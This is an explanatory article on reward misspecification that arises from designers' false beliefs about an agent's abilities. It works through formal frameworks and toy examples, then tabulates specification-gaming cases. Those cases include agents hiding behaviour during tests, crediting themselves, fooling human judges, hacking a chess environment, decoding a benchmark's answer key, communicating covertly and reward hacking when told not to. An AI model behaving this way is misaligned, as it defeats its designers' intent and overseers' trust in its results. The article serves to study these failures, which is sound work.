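# Reward specifications written under false beliefs about what the agent can do

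## How a reward function depends on beliefs about the agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns a task from scores instead of step-by-step instructions. The designer, a person or team, writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the agent may reach or each action it may take there. The agent then searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Reward misspecification is the failure in which the agent earns a high total through behaviour the designer rejects.

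A designer chooses a reward function by predicting how the agent will respond to it, and that prediction rests on beliefs about what the agent can do, how well it searches and where it will run. When those beliefs are false, a reward that expresses the designer's wishes well enough can still produce behaviour the designer never wanted. Researchers have mostly blamed this failure on the difficulty of turning human wishes into numbers, but *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes false beliefs about the agent as a foundational cause of misalignment that earlier work overlooked. The paper argues that the problem remains even when the user only states a plain goal, which people find much easier than writing a reward function. In its example, a user asks a household robot for tea and expects it to climb a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The robot cannot climb ladders, and the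 shortest plan for making tea uses the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

### Markov decision processes, policies and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a discount factor and a starting state. A state describes everything about the situation that matters for what happens next; for a robot carrying a parcel, that might be the square it stands on. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Markov" means the model assumes this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward function R(s, a) gives the score for taking action a in state s.

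The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. An agent that receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … maximises its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. In a task that is sure to end, γ can equal 1, and the return is then a plain sum.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, shows why a fixed list of moves is not enough. In Gao's grid of three rows and four columns, a robot's move goes sideways one time in five, so the same five moves can leave it on many different squares, and it needs an instruction for each. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and a task may have several. Changing one number in the reward can change the optimal policy a lot, as in Gao's grid, which has one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. When each step has a reward of −0.04, the robot goes a long way round to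 stay clear of the bad exit. When the reward for each step is below about −1.63, it generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one.

The optimal policy depends as much on the rest of the MDP as on the reward function the designer writes. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) therefore separates the reward from the rest of the MDP and keeps two versions of the rest. The designer's model, D^H (H for human), contains the actions, effects and starting conditions the designer believes the agent has. The agent's model, D^R (R for robot), contains the ones it really has. The designer works out the reward using D^H, and the agent maximises it in D^R.

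The proxy reward is the reward function the designer writes, and the true reward is a function that would rank outcomes as the designer does. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues built small test environments that contain both, with the proxy visible to the agent and the true reward hidden. In one environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and a box stands in the way. The quick route pushes the box into a position from which it can't be moved back. The hidden function subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, but the visible function includes neither penalty. The two learning algorithms the team tested learned to do well on the visible reward but did badly on the hidden one.

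Outside a test suite, nobody has the true reward written down, and it may not exist. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue that once D^H and D^R differ, a reward that is right in one can be wrong in the other, so it no longer makes sense to speak of a single true reward.

Beliefs also enter the standard definition of reward design. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) adopts a definition with four parts: a true reward, a set of proxies to choose from, a model of the world and a model of the agent. The designer looks for the proxy that would lead the modelled agent to do well by the true reward in the modelled world. Both models are the designer's beliefs, and either may be wrong for the agent that eventually runs.

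### A delivery robot and a locked door

Suppose a robot carries parcels across one floor of a building. The designer gives it +10 on arrival and −1 per step to discourage delay, with no discounting. The designer believes the only route is a corridor six steps long, which gives a return of 10 − 6 = 4.

A laboratory lies between the start and the destination. The designer thinks its door is locked, but the robot can push it open and cross the laboratory in two steps. The return is 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot takes this route every time.

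The designer wants the laboratory left alone and would have said so if anyone had asked. The reward has no penalty for entering it because there seemed to be nothing to penalise. Only a penalty above 4 would have changed the robot's choice:

| Route | Steps | Return with no penalty | Return with a penalty of 2 | Return with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Laboratory | 2 | 8 | 6 | 3 |

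The threshold of 4 is specific to this set-up. With a discount factor of 0.9, the corridor returns about 1.2 and the laboratory 7.1, so a penalty applied at the door would have to exceed 5.9.

The designer believed that no route passed through the laboratory, so under that belief a penalty of 5 for entering it could never have lowered the agent's return. Even a slight doubt about the lock would have been a reason to add the penalty. The designer left it out because they were certain the laboratory was locked.

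### Telling a belief error from a value error

The two kinds of mistake differ in whether the reward would have worked had the designer's beliefs been true. A belief error is a misspecification that would disappear if the beliefs behind it were true. The delivery robot's designer made a belief error, because the robot would take the corridor under the same reward if the door were locked.

Now suppose the designer knows that the door opens and how short the crossing is, and sets the penalty at 2. The laboratory still returns 6 against the corridor's 4, so the robot still goes through the laboratory. This is a value error, because the penalty understates how much the designer cares about the laboratory, and a more accurate picture of the robot would not fix that. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this pattern misweighting, where the proxy and the true reward cover the same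 concerns but differ on their relative importance. The paper's other two categories are proxies that use the wrong measure for a concept and proxies that measure over too narrow a domain. All three categories are defined by how the proxy differs from the true reward, regardless of the cause, so a missing laboratory penalty is classified the same way whether the designer was misinformed or careless.

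The test is limited because it requires knowing what the designer believed at the time, which nobody can learn just by reading the code or watching the robot. If a third designer knew about the door but forgot to write a penalty, the reward function would still be +10 and −1 and the robot would take the same route, but the mistake would be a value error. The missing penalties in the box gridworld are ambiguous in the same way, because the designer could have thought the box could not get stuck or could have forgotten about it.

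The distinction matters because the repairs differ. Telling the original designer that the door opens will probably lead them to set a sensible penalty. The designer who chose 2 already knows that it opens, so telling them would give them no new information.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) divides a designer's uncertainty into two kinds. Empirical uncertainty is about how the world works, while specification uncertainty comes from not having had time to write down something one could in principle write down. A designer can have both kinds about the transitions and the starting state, but only specification uncertainty about the true reward, because the paper assumes that people could spell out their own preferences given enough time. This distinction is close to the one between belief and value errors, but the parallel is not exact because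 an unsure designer can hedge, whereas the delivery designer was sure.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three authors, does not cover the delivery designer's case. It assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment. A designer who surveys a building and fits the reward to it violates that assumption. The assumption suits the paper's purpose, which is to prove how much information about human preferences a safe reward must carry, but it means the paper attributes the whole gap between proxy and true reward to the complexity of those preferences.

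Designers can also make the opposite mistake and credit the agent with an ability it lacks. Suppose that in a different building the destination is at the top of a flight of stairs, and the designer wrongly thinks the robot can climb them. The robot can't reach the +10. If it waits for the episode to end after 20 steps, its return is −20. If it drives off the edge of a loading dock, the episode ends at once with a return of −1, so it drives off the dock. As with the bad exit in Gao's grid, ending the episode as quickly as possible is optimal because every step is penalized and no good outcome is within reach.

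This also counts as a belief error under the test, because any route of ten steps or fewer would have earned more reward than the dock if the robot had been able to climb. Since it cannot climb, it optimises only the step cost, which the designer meant as a minor incentive. This error is harder to repair than the laboratory one. A penalty above 19 on the dock would keep the robot waiting inside, but no change to the numbers in the reward would get the parcel upstairs.

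### The beliefs a reward relies on

The door and the stairs both concern what the agent can do. A reward relies on other beliefs as well:

- Available actions: what the agent is able to do at all, such as open a door or climb stairs.
- Effects of actions: what each action leads to, such as whether pushing the door sets off an alarm.
- Strength of optimisation: how good the agent is at finding high-scoring behaviour that nobody showed it.
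- Deployment conditions: where and when the agent will run, and whether a door locked during testing stays locked.
- What the evaluator can see: whether the person or program giving the score would notice a trip through the laboratory.

A mistake about which actions an agent can take can lead to specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the written objective while defeating its purpose. A mistake about how well the agent optimises can go unnoticed for longer. The delivery reward looks correct if a clumsy robot never tries the door, and the fault shows only when a more capable robot replaces it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove an extreme version of this, in which, under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe and catastrophe results from the agent's competence.

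The standard example of a false belief about deployment conditions is Alice, an engineer in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. She expects her robot to meet grass and dirt paths and writes a reward for those, but the robot meets lava. Leike and colleagues built an environment that illustrates a false belief about the evaluator. Stepping on a certain tile is punished only while a supervisor is present, which is half the time, and the agent can observe whether the supervisor is there. A designer who thinks the punishment always applies is wrong in half the episodes.

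### Cases the test does not settle

The delivery designer had a belief about the door, but another designer might never have thought about it. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) treats this as a separate condition, in which a decision maker knows of only some of the available actions, and suggests thinking of robot designers this way. Most humanoid robots have more than 20 degrees of freedom. A designer can program walking on a level floor by hand, but nobody can list in advance everything the robot might do on uneven rocks.

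Someone who is unaware of an action has no belief about it, true or false, so it is unclear what "had the designer's beliefs been true" would mean. One answer is to treat the action as missing from the designer's model. Mechergui and Sreedharan do this in one of their 2024 test problems, where the robot can use a movable walkway that the human does not know about. This rule is convenient and counts every unconsidered action as a belief error, but it credits the designer with a firm view that the action was impossible, when the designer had no view. Alice's mistake can be classified as an error of belief, because her reward would have worked in a world of grass and dirt, or as an error of values, because she cared about lava and left it out. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) includes details that "did not occur to the designer" in its list of reasons why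 a reward may be wrong, which covers both kinds of error.

Alice has a clear preference, and so does the tea drinker in *Goal Alignment*, who would never think to say that tea needs water because no other way of making it comes to mind. Cases where the designer has no preference until the question comes up are harder. Suppose the designer learns that the robot cuts through a storeroom and decides, after some thought, that it shouldn't. It is doubtful whether the reward was wrong before the designer decided this.

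Whether a mistake is a value error or a belief error can depend on a detail of what the designer believed. The penalty of 2 was a value error because that designer knew the crossing took two steps. A designer who thought it took five would have expected a return of 10 − 5 − 2 = 3, less than the corridor's 4, and given that belief would have been right to think the penalty sufficient. For that designer, the same penalty is a belief error. A designer who has every fact right but miscalculates fits neither category well, and Mechergui and Sreedharan list limited powers of inference as a cause separate from false beliefs. They exclude plain bugs in the reward code.

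The same difficulty arises with language models, where the objective is given as a sentence. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a user who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. The paper suggests that the user may have assumed the chatbot knew what was wanted, or may have forgotten to say. In the first case, the user had a false belief about the chatbot, and the request would have worked if that belief had been true. In the second, the request was incomplete regardless of what the chatbot could do.

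## A formal definition of the mismatch

Applying the test for a belief error strictly requires defining what the designer wanted, what the designer expected the agent to do, and when the result counts as a failure. *Expectation Alignment*, by Mechergui and Sreedharan, defines all three. It starts from behaviour. The designer wants the agent to reach some situations and avoid others, and writes a reward to bring that about.

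### From expectations to misspecification

Mechergui and Sreedharan call an MDP without its reward function a domain. The domain the designer believes in, D^H, and the agent's actual domain, D^R, have the same states and starting state. The designer can be wrong about which actions exist, what they do and how heavily the agent discounts the future. In the delivery example, pushing the laboratory door does not move the robot in D^H but puts it inside the laboratory in D^R.

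The framework describes behaviour by occupancy frequency, which is the expected number of visits to a state when a visit at step t counts as γᵗ:

x^π(s) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

A robot on the laboratory route is in the laboratory at step 1, so with γ = 0.9 the laboratory's frequency is 0.9, compared with 0 on the corridor route. A policy also has a frequency for each state s and action a, which measures how often it takes a in s. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward R(s, a).

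An expectation element consists of a set of states, a relation such as = or >, and a threshold k between 0 and 1. A policy satisfies the element if the total frequency of those states stands in that relation to k. The delivery designer has two elements, since they expect the agent to reach the destination (⟨{destination}, >, 0⟩) and never to enter the laboratory (⟨{laboratory}, =, 0⟩).

Thresholds other than zero can express more precise wishes. Multiplying every frequency by 1 − γ makes them add up to 1. (In the paper's own equations they add up to 1/(1 − γ), which does not fit the stated range of k but makes no difference when k is 0.) After this scaling, a robot that arrives at step t and stays there has a frequency of γᵗ at the destination. With γ = 0.9, that frequency is about 0.53 for arrival at step 6 and 0.48 for step 7, so the element ⟨{destination}, ≥, 0.5⟩ requires arrival within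 six steps. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that people's wishes can be written this way, not that people think in such numbers.

The planning function P^H takes a domain and a reward and returns the set of policies the designer thinks the agent might adopt, which need not be optimal. A reward is human-sufficient if every policy in that set satisfies every expectation element in D^H. The delivery reward of +10 on arrival and −1 per step is human-sufficient because the best policy in D^H takes the corridor.

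A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in D^R violates at least one expectation element. The delivery reward is misspecified because the optimal policy in D^R crosses the laboratory. A reward is also misspecified if a good policy and a bad one tie for optimal. This is strict but reasonable, since the designer does not control how the agent breaks ties.

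Finally, a policy is expectation-aligned if it satisfies every element in D^R, as the corridor route does. The paper's definition mentions the written reward, but the condition doesn't depend on it. A policy that has the robot wander the corridor for an hour before delivering the parcel is therefore also expectation-aligned, unless D^R includes something like the 0.5 threshold.

The human-sufficiency condition separates belief errors from value errors. The designer who knew about the door and set the penalty at 2 had an accurate model, in which the best policy crosses the laboratory. That reward was never human-sufficient, so the definition of misspecification does not apply to it. The definition does cover a designer who has every fact right but miscalculates, a case the informal test left unsettled. The planning function then returns the corridor route even though the laboratory route scores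 higher, and the reward is misspecified although D^H and D^R are identical.

### The two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that a designer with false beliefs may be unable to write a good reward. Their Theorem 1 states that, for some choice of D^H, D^R and expectation set, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified.

The proof uses one example. An agent can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can't act further in either. The designer wants the agent to reach the safe state and believes that the left switch leads there, but the right one does. The agent acts only once and R(s, a) rewards actions, so the reward function here is two numbers, one per switch. For the designer to predict the safe outcome, the left switch must have the higher number. The agent then presses left and ends up in the unsafe state. Equal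 numbers don't help, because pressing left would still be an optimal policy.

The weak point is the rule that nothing can happen in the end states. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention in a footnote that they leave limits on the available actions out of their formal definitions, and by those definitions the agent can act everywhere. Suppose, then, that the end states last for ever and the designer pays 1 for each step spent in the safe one. With γ = 0.9 the returns are:

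| Reward | Designer's model: press left | Designer's model: press right | Agent's model: press left | Agent's model: press right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for pressing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 per step in the safe state | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Under the reward in the bottom row, the designer predicts left, the agent presses right, and the agent is safe. The designer is still wrong about the switches, but the mistake does no harm because the reward is for the outcome, whichever switch the agent presses. Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards only to states in their experiments, so this particular clash could not have occurred there.

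Theorem 1 is nevertheless true, as a trivial example shows. The designer who wrongly thought that the robot could climb stairs wanted a parcel delivered to the floor above. No policy in D^R delivers it, so every reward is misspecified. Mechergui and Sreedharan mean something stronger, since they stress that the agent in their example can achieve the desired outcome.

A different example establishes the stronger version. (The example, the objection to the two switches and the derivation in the next subsection are this reference's own and do not appear in the paper.) A patrol robot goes to either the archive or the server room and stays there for the night. The designer wants each room to have some chance of a visit. The robot has two buttons:

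| | Button 1 | Button 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's model | always the archive | either room, even odds |
| Agent's model | either room, even odds | always the server room |

The reward must make button 2 better in the designer's model and button 1 better in the agent's. Each model has a suitable reward on its own, but no reward that values button presses and rooms separately works in both. In both models, changing from button 1 to button 2 moves half of the probability from the archive to the server room, so the change is worth the same amount in each, and that amount can't be positive in one and negative in the other. A reward that also depended on where a press leads could work in both models by adding a bonus when button 1 leads to the server room, but this designer believes that never happens.

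In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already proved a result close to Theorem 1. They showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. In their example, the task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the effects are reversed. An agent that does the task settles in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second, so no reward that depends only on the state can favour the task in both.

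Abel and colleagues suspected that similar cases exist for rewards on state-action pairs. Their own example is not one of them, because a reward of 1 for each prescribed action and 0 for everything else works in both environments. In their example, the task concerns actions but the reward can depend only on states, which is the reverse of the two-switch problem.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that Theorem 1 rules out methods, such as inverse reward design, that look for one reward to fit both the imagined and the real environment. This conclusion is too broad, because the theorem shows that such a reward may not exist but doesn't show how often that happens. Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a finite list of environments with the same states and actions and finds one reward that works in all of them, if one exists. A designer who is unsure which of two models is right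 could use this algorithm, but a designer who is certain of the wrong model would not include the right one in the list.

### A reward that is right in both models

For a large class of ordinary tasks, one reward works in both models. Suppose both models are finite, the designer wants the agent to reach one goal state and never enter certain forbidden states, and in each model some policy does both. The reward gives 1 for every step in the goal state, subtracts a penalty C for every step in a forbidden state, and gives 0 everywhere else.

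A policy that does what the designer wants has a positive return, because it reaches the goal and pays no penalty. A policy that never reaches the goal returns 0 at best, so it is not optimal. The remaining policies reach the goal but also enter a forbidden state. A finite model has finitely many policies of the kind that fix one action per state, so among those that enter forbidden states there is a smallest total frequency of doing so. Call it ε. Payments at the goal can't add up to more than 1/(1 − γ), so a policy that enters a forbidden state returns at most

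1/(1 − γ) − Cε

This is zero or less once C reaches 1/((1 − γ)ε), and then only policies that reach the goal and stay out of the forbidden states are optimal. The larger of the C values calculated for the two models works for both. If the designer expects the agent to behave optimally, the reward is human-sufficient and not misspecified.

For the delivery robot, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.9, the formula gives a penalty C of about 11.1, which is larger than necessary. Under this reward, the corridor route returns 5.3 and the laboratory route returns 8.1 − 0.9C, so any penalty above 3.1 makes the corridor the better route.

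In D^H no policy enters the laboratory, so the reward is human-sufficient whether C is 0, 12 or a million. In practice, then, a good reward often exists that the designer would accept, but the designer leaves out the term that makes it good because it looks pointless. Mechergui and Sreedharan observe the same about expectations in general, noting that a designer who thinks a robot can't jump onto the table may not bother to rule it out.

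Research on safe control supports the claim that a large enough penalty works. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves this for systems without randomness, provided there is a limit on how long an agent can put off an unavoidable failure. Above some finite penalty, every optimal controller avoids failure whenever it can, and raising the penalty further does not harm performance on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) contains a similar result, in which an unsafe state traps the agent and it receives a penalty of C at every step thereafter.

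The penalty required depends on what else the reward contains. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to stay within a range of distances. When they rewarded it only for reaching its target equilibrium, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the right position regardless of its speed, it needed a penalty of 111. A satellite that crashes can't reach its target, but the delivery robot can cross the laboratory and still deliver the parcel, so it needs more than a token penalty even when it is rewarded only for the delivery.

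A cautious designer might then add huge penalties for everything undesirable, including things that seem impossible. But the designer would have to think of the laboratory to put it on the list, and the required size of the penalty depends on D^R, the model the designer has wrong. In Massiani and colleagues' bound, the penalty grows exponentially with the time an agent can delay a failure it can no longer avoid, relative to how far ahead the agent looks. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) point out in *ROSARL* that penalties that are too large also slow learning, while ones that are too small leave unsafe behaviour in place. In their method, the agent learns a suitable penalty as it trains.

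The derivation also covers only "never" and "at some point", so it leaves out the case where the designer will accept a small risk. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, the best policy within the permitted risk takes a dangerous but rewarding action one time in ten. If the penalty is below 10, the agent always takes the action. If it is above 10, the agent never does, and at exactly 10 it is indifferent among all frequencies. A penalty above 10 therefore keeps the agent safe but gives up the reward that the designer was willing to take a risk for. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves the general reason, which is that no reward of the usual kind makes a randomised policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often, the only optimal one. The restriction to a single goal state matters too, as the patrol robot shows.

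### The cup of tea and the question that fails

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan) explains why asking the designer what they left out of a goal does not work. It simplifies the problem to planning without rewards or chance. A state is a list of true facts, an action adds some facts and deletes others, and a plan is a sequence of actions. The designer states a goal G^H, which is a set of facts, but wants a possibly larger set G\*. The stated goal is misaligned if some plan the agent can carry out achieves G^H without achieving all of G\*.

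In the tea example, G^H contains a single fact, that there is tea, and G\* also requires good leaves. The plan that uses the poor leaves achieves G^H but not G\*, so the goal is misaligned. The paper allows for both a designer who forgot to mention the leaves and one who never considered that the robot might use poor ones, and the definition covers both because it refers only to the agent's model. It also applies to every workable plan, while the later definition for rewards applies only to optimal policies. A request for tea would therefore be misaligned even if the good leaves were closer, as long as some workable plan used the poor ones.

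Along with the goal, the designer supplies a plan that reflects their beliefs about what the robot can do: fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb, but if it has a copy of D^H, it can simulate the plan in that model and inspect the final state. Assuming the plan would satisfy the designer, everything in G\* holds in that state, but so do facts the designer probably doesn't care about, such as where the ladder stands and that the robot used it. The robot can't make "the robot used the ladder" true, so it needs to know whether that fact belongs to G\*.

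Suppose the agent asks, "Is that all you want?" The designer honestly says yes, because they check the goal against the same beliefs that made it incomplete. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, a tea drinker who never thought to mention water won't think of it when asked this question. The delivery designer would give the same answer about the laboratory, since in D^H the reward already secures everything they want.

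A question about one particular fact works better, because once the agent raises a possibility, the designer can judge it without having thought of it first. For example, the agent could ask whether the designer would mind tea made without water, or a robot in the laboratory. Mechergui and Sreedharan build a procedure for choosing such questions.

The designer leaves out the laboratory because they think no route goes through it, but leaves out water because they think every route does. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) studies the second kind of omission. It uses the term "bottleneck" for a state that every successful route must pass through. In its example, a tourist asks for the way to an art museum, not knowing that the city has a metro, and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. The tourist may want to see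 those places but has no reason to ask for them. If a guide sends the tourist by metro, the tourist reaches the museum as requested but misses the sights along the way.

Tulli and colleagues test whether a state is a bottleneck by giving the goal a small reward and the state a much larger penalty. If the best achievable return is still positive, some route to the goal avoids the state, so it is not a bottleneck. They also write that asking people for a complete list of such subgoals in advance "has been shown to fail". This overstates the evidence. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue the point from examples like the water, and the experiments in both their papers took answers from a stored list of correct goals instead of from human participants.

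### What the assumptions cost

The *Expectation Alignment* framework assumes, for simplicity, that the designer and the agent describe the world with the same states. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that it is enough for each of the agent's states to correspond to one of the designer's, as when the designer has a coarser picture of the same world. But the designer can't have expectations about distinctions that picture leaves out. If the delivery designer thinks of everything between the start and the destination as a single state, "on the way", no expectation element can distinguish the corridor from the laboratory, so a robot that cuts through the laboratory satisfies the whole expectation set.

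Because its two models share a starting state, the later framework also cannot directly express a false belief about where the agent begins. *Goal Alignment* gives the designer and the agent separate starting states. The later framework could get the same effect with an artificial first state that leads to different states in the two models.

Both papers assume that the agent knows D^H. Mechergui and Sreedharan justify this by pointing to existing work on learning people's beliefs from their behaviour, but it is a strong assumption, because an agent that knows D^H already knows exactly where the designer is mistaken. Tulli and colleagues relax the assumption and give the agent a set of models that the designer might hold. They note that such a set is always available, because it can include every possible way the actions might work. But a set that broad makes every state a possible unstated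 subgoal, because for any state it includes a model in which every route passes through that state. The agent then has little basis for deciding which states to ask about, unless somebody can rule out most of the models.

The remaining assumption is about how capable the designer thinks the agent is. Mechergui and Sreedharan acknowledge that people may underestimate an agent's reasoning ability. Their general definitions could cover this, since P^H can return any set of policies, but their method assumes that P^H returns the optimal ones. A designer might know that the laboratory door opens but be sure that the robot will never discover this. D^H is then accurate, and its optimal policy goes through the laboratory. An agent that assumes the designer expected optimal behaviour will infer that the designer foresaw and accepted this route, and will cross the laboratory without asking.

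In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan replace perfect optimisation with a noisy version, in which the probability of a policy is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the policy's return and β is a positive measure of rationality. Under the original delivery reward, without discounting, the laboratory route has a return of 8 and the corridor route 4, so with β = 1 the laboratory route is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. Lowering β narrows the gap, but the better route remains more likely at any positive value. The formula therefore can't describe a designer who is confident that the robot won't find the door, though it can describe one who is unsure.

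## Actions the designer thought impossible: what the case collections show

The delivery robot is hypothetical, but real agents have often done things their designers thought impossible. Several published collections record such cases, and they leave little doubt that reward functions go wrong in practice. They are less useful for finding out why, because most entries describe what the agent did but not what the designer believed.

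### Where the cases come from

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) published, to their knowledge, the first such collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Digital evolution is a search method that keeps the best of a population of candidate solutions, copies them with small random changes and repeats. A fitness function scores the candidates, as a reward function would. The organisers used the field's mailing lists to ask for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. The researchers behind each published anecdote became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

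In the same year, DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna merged several older lists into one public list of specification gaming. It had 30 cases in April 2018 and about 60 two years later, when she and eight colleagues discussed it in the essay *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy with entries up to 2021, briefly describes each case and gives its original source. A later copy, under the heading *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 cases, the newest from 2023, and adds the designer's intended and specified goals. Some of its newer entries concern language models, including one in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to convince a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future.

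*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel to the 2018 collection, with Lehman and Krakovna among the co-authors. It contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. The team mostly left out tests designed to see whether a model will manipulate or deceive, and looked for surprises in work that had some other aim. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the fullest summary of incidents from 2025 and 2026. It draws on reports by AI companies and outside evaluators.

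### Capturing a task and implementing it

In their essay, Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to several causes. The designer may describe the desired outcome incompletely, or add intermediate rewards that change which behaviour is best. People who score the agent may misjudge what they see, and the agent may be able to influence the mechanism that produces its reward. The cause closest to a belief error is a false assumption about the environment, as when the designer of a traffic system assumes that the routing infrastructure has no bugs an agent could exploit. Krakovna and colleagues add that designers seldom make such assumptions explicitly, and that more often they don't think of the detail at all.

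A reader asked why the other problems would matter if a designer could faithfully capture the human concept of the task. Krakovna replied that the designer would still have to implement the reward using correct assumptions about the environment and keep the agent from tampering with it. On this view, capturing the concept is a design problem, and the other two are implementation problems.

This division resembles the one between value errors and belief errors, but it sorts faults by where they occur in the specification, regardless of why the designer made them. The essay counts a robot arm that flips a Lego brick instead of stacking it as a case of incomplete description, because the designer didn't specify that the brick must be the right way up. But a designer who thought the arm couldn't turn a brick over would have had no reason to specify that. The description would then be incomplete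 because of a false belief, like the delivery reward with no penalty for the laboratory.

### Twelve cases

For each of twelve cases, the table shows whether the objective would have worked if the designer's beliefs had been true, which is the test for a belief error. A belief is marked "stated" if the account reports what the designer expected, and "inferred" if it is reconstructed from the objective and the agent's behaviour.

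The gripper, the organisms and the swimmers come from Lehman and colleagues, and the hand from Krakovna's essay. The boat race comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The text model and Eurisko, an early program that searched for useful rules of thumb, come from the two copies of Krakovna's list. The chess case is from *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, and the 2026 cases are from Rogero.

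| Case | Objective | Belief it relied on | What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled gripper, 2015 | Move a box to as many places on a table as possible | The arm can only push the box (stated) | Forced its fingers open against the box and carried it | Belief error |
| Organisms playing dead, 2001 | Survive a filter that deletes mutants which replicate faster than their parents | Replication rates can no longer rise (stated) | Stopped replicating during the test and replicated faster outside it | Belief error |
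| Twitching swimmers, 1994 | Swim fast in a simulator | The simulator handles fast movements correctly (inferred) | Twitched small body parts, so that numerical errors added speed | Belief error |
| Eurisko's self-crediting rule, reported 1984 | Earn credit for valuable discoveries | Only the real discoverer gets the credit (inferred) | Entered its own name on the most valuable discoveries | Belief error |
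| Hand before the camera, 2017 | Win approval from people judging a grasping task | The camera view shows whether the hand holds the object (inferred) | Hovered between the camera and the object | Belief error |
| Flipped Lego brick, 2017 | Get the brick's bottom face above a set height | The bottom face rises only if the arm lifts the brick (inferred) | Turned the brick over | Unclear |
| Boat race, 2016 | Score points in a racing game | The score reflects finishing the race (stated) | Circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets | Unclear |
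| Text model, 2019 | Human approval, with the sign reversed by accident | The code computes the intended reward (inferred) | Wrote fluent, obscene text | Neither (coding bug) |
| Chess, 2025 | Beat a strong chess engine | None; the researchers were looking for cheating | Hacked the game environment | Test does not apply |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2026 | Score well with a reward model for a "Nerdy" persona | The reward model scores only the persona (inferred) | Kept mentioning goblins and gremlins | Value error |
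| BrowseComp answer key, 2026 | Answer test questions with internet access | The model can't identify the test and decode its answers (inferred) | Did so in two runs and failed in sixteen other attempts | Belief error |
| OpenAI's training agents, 2026 | Score well on assigned tests | Patching the flaws will stop the agents using an internal system to communicate (inferred) | Found a new way to communicate, then attacked another company | Belief error |

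The goblin case shows why the test has to exclude beliefs about the reward itself. If "I thought this reward captured what I wanted" counted, every value error would become a belief error. OpenAI's reward model happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned mischievous creatures, so models trained with it mentioned them more, and their output went into the training of later models. The fault was in the scoring, and a more accurate picture of the chatbot's abilities would not have changed anything, because OpenAI already knew that a chatbot can write about goblins.

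Sources disagree about the reward in the Lego brick case. The later copy of the list gives the goal as maximising the height of the bottom face. A reader of the essay objected that the arm should then have put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the face further. Krakovna explained that the agent received a fixed bonus once the face was above 3 cm, so flipping the brick was the easiest way to collect it. The bonus was meant to help the agent learn. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a basic set-up with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and the full task was complete only when the bricks were stacked. It is not known whether the team thought the arm couldn't flip a brick or never considered it.

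Language models add a difficulty, because one designer may write the training reward and another the prompt. The chess researchers, who wrote the prompt, did not believe cheating was impossible. The developers who trained the models may have believed it was, but the study doesn't cover their expectations. Adding the missing instruction to the prompt doesn't always fix the problem either. Rogero reproduces results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts under the original prompt. The rate was 70% when METR added "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

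### The gripper that could not open

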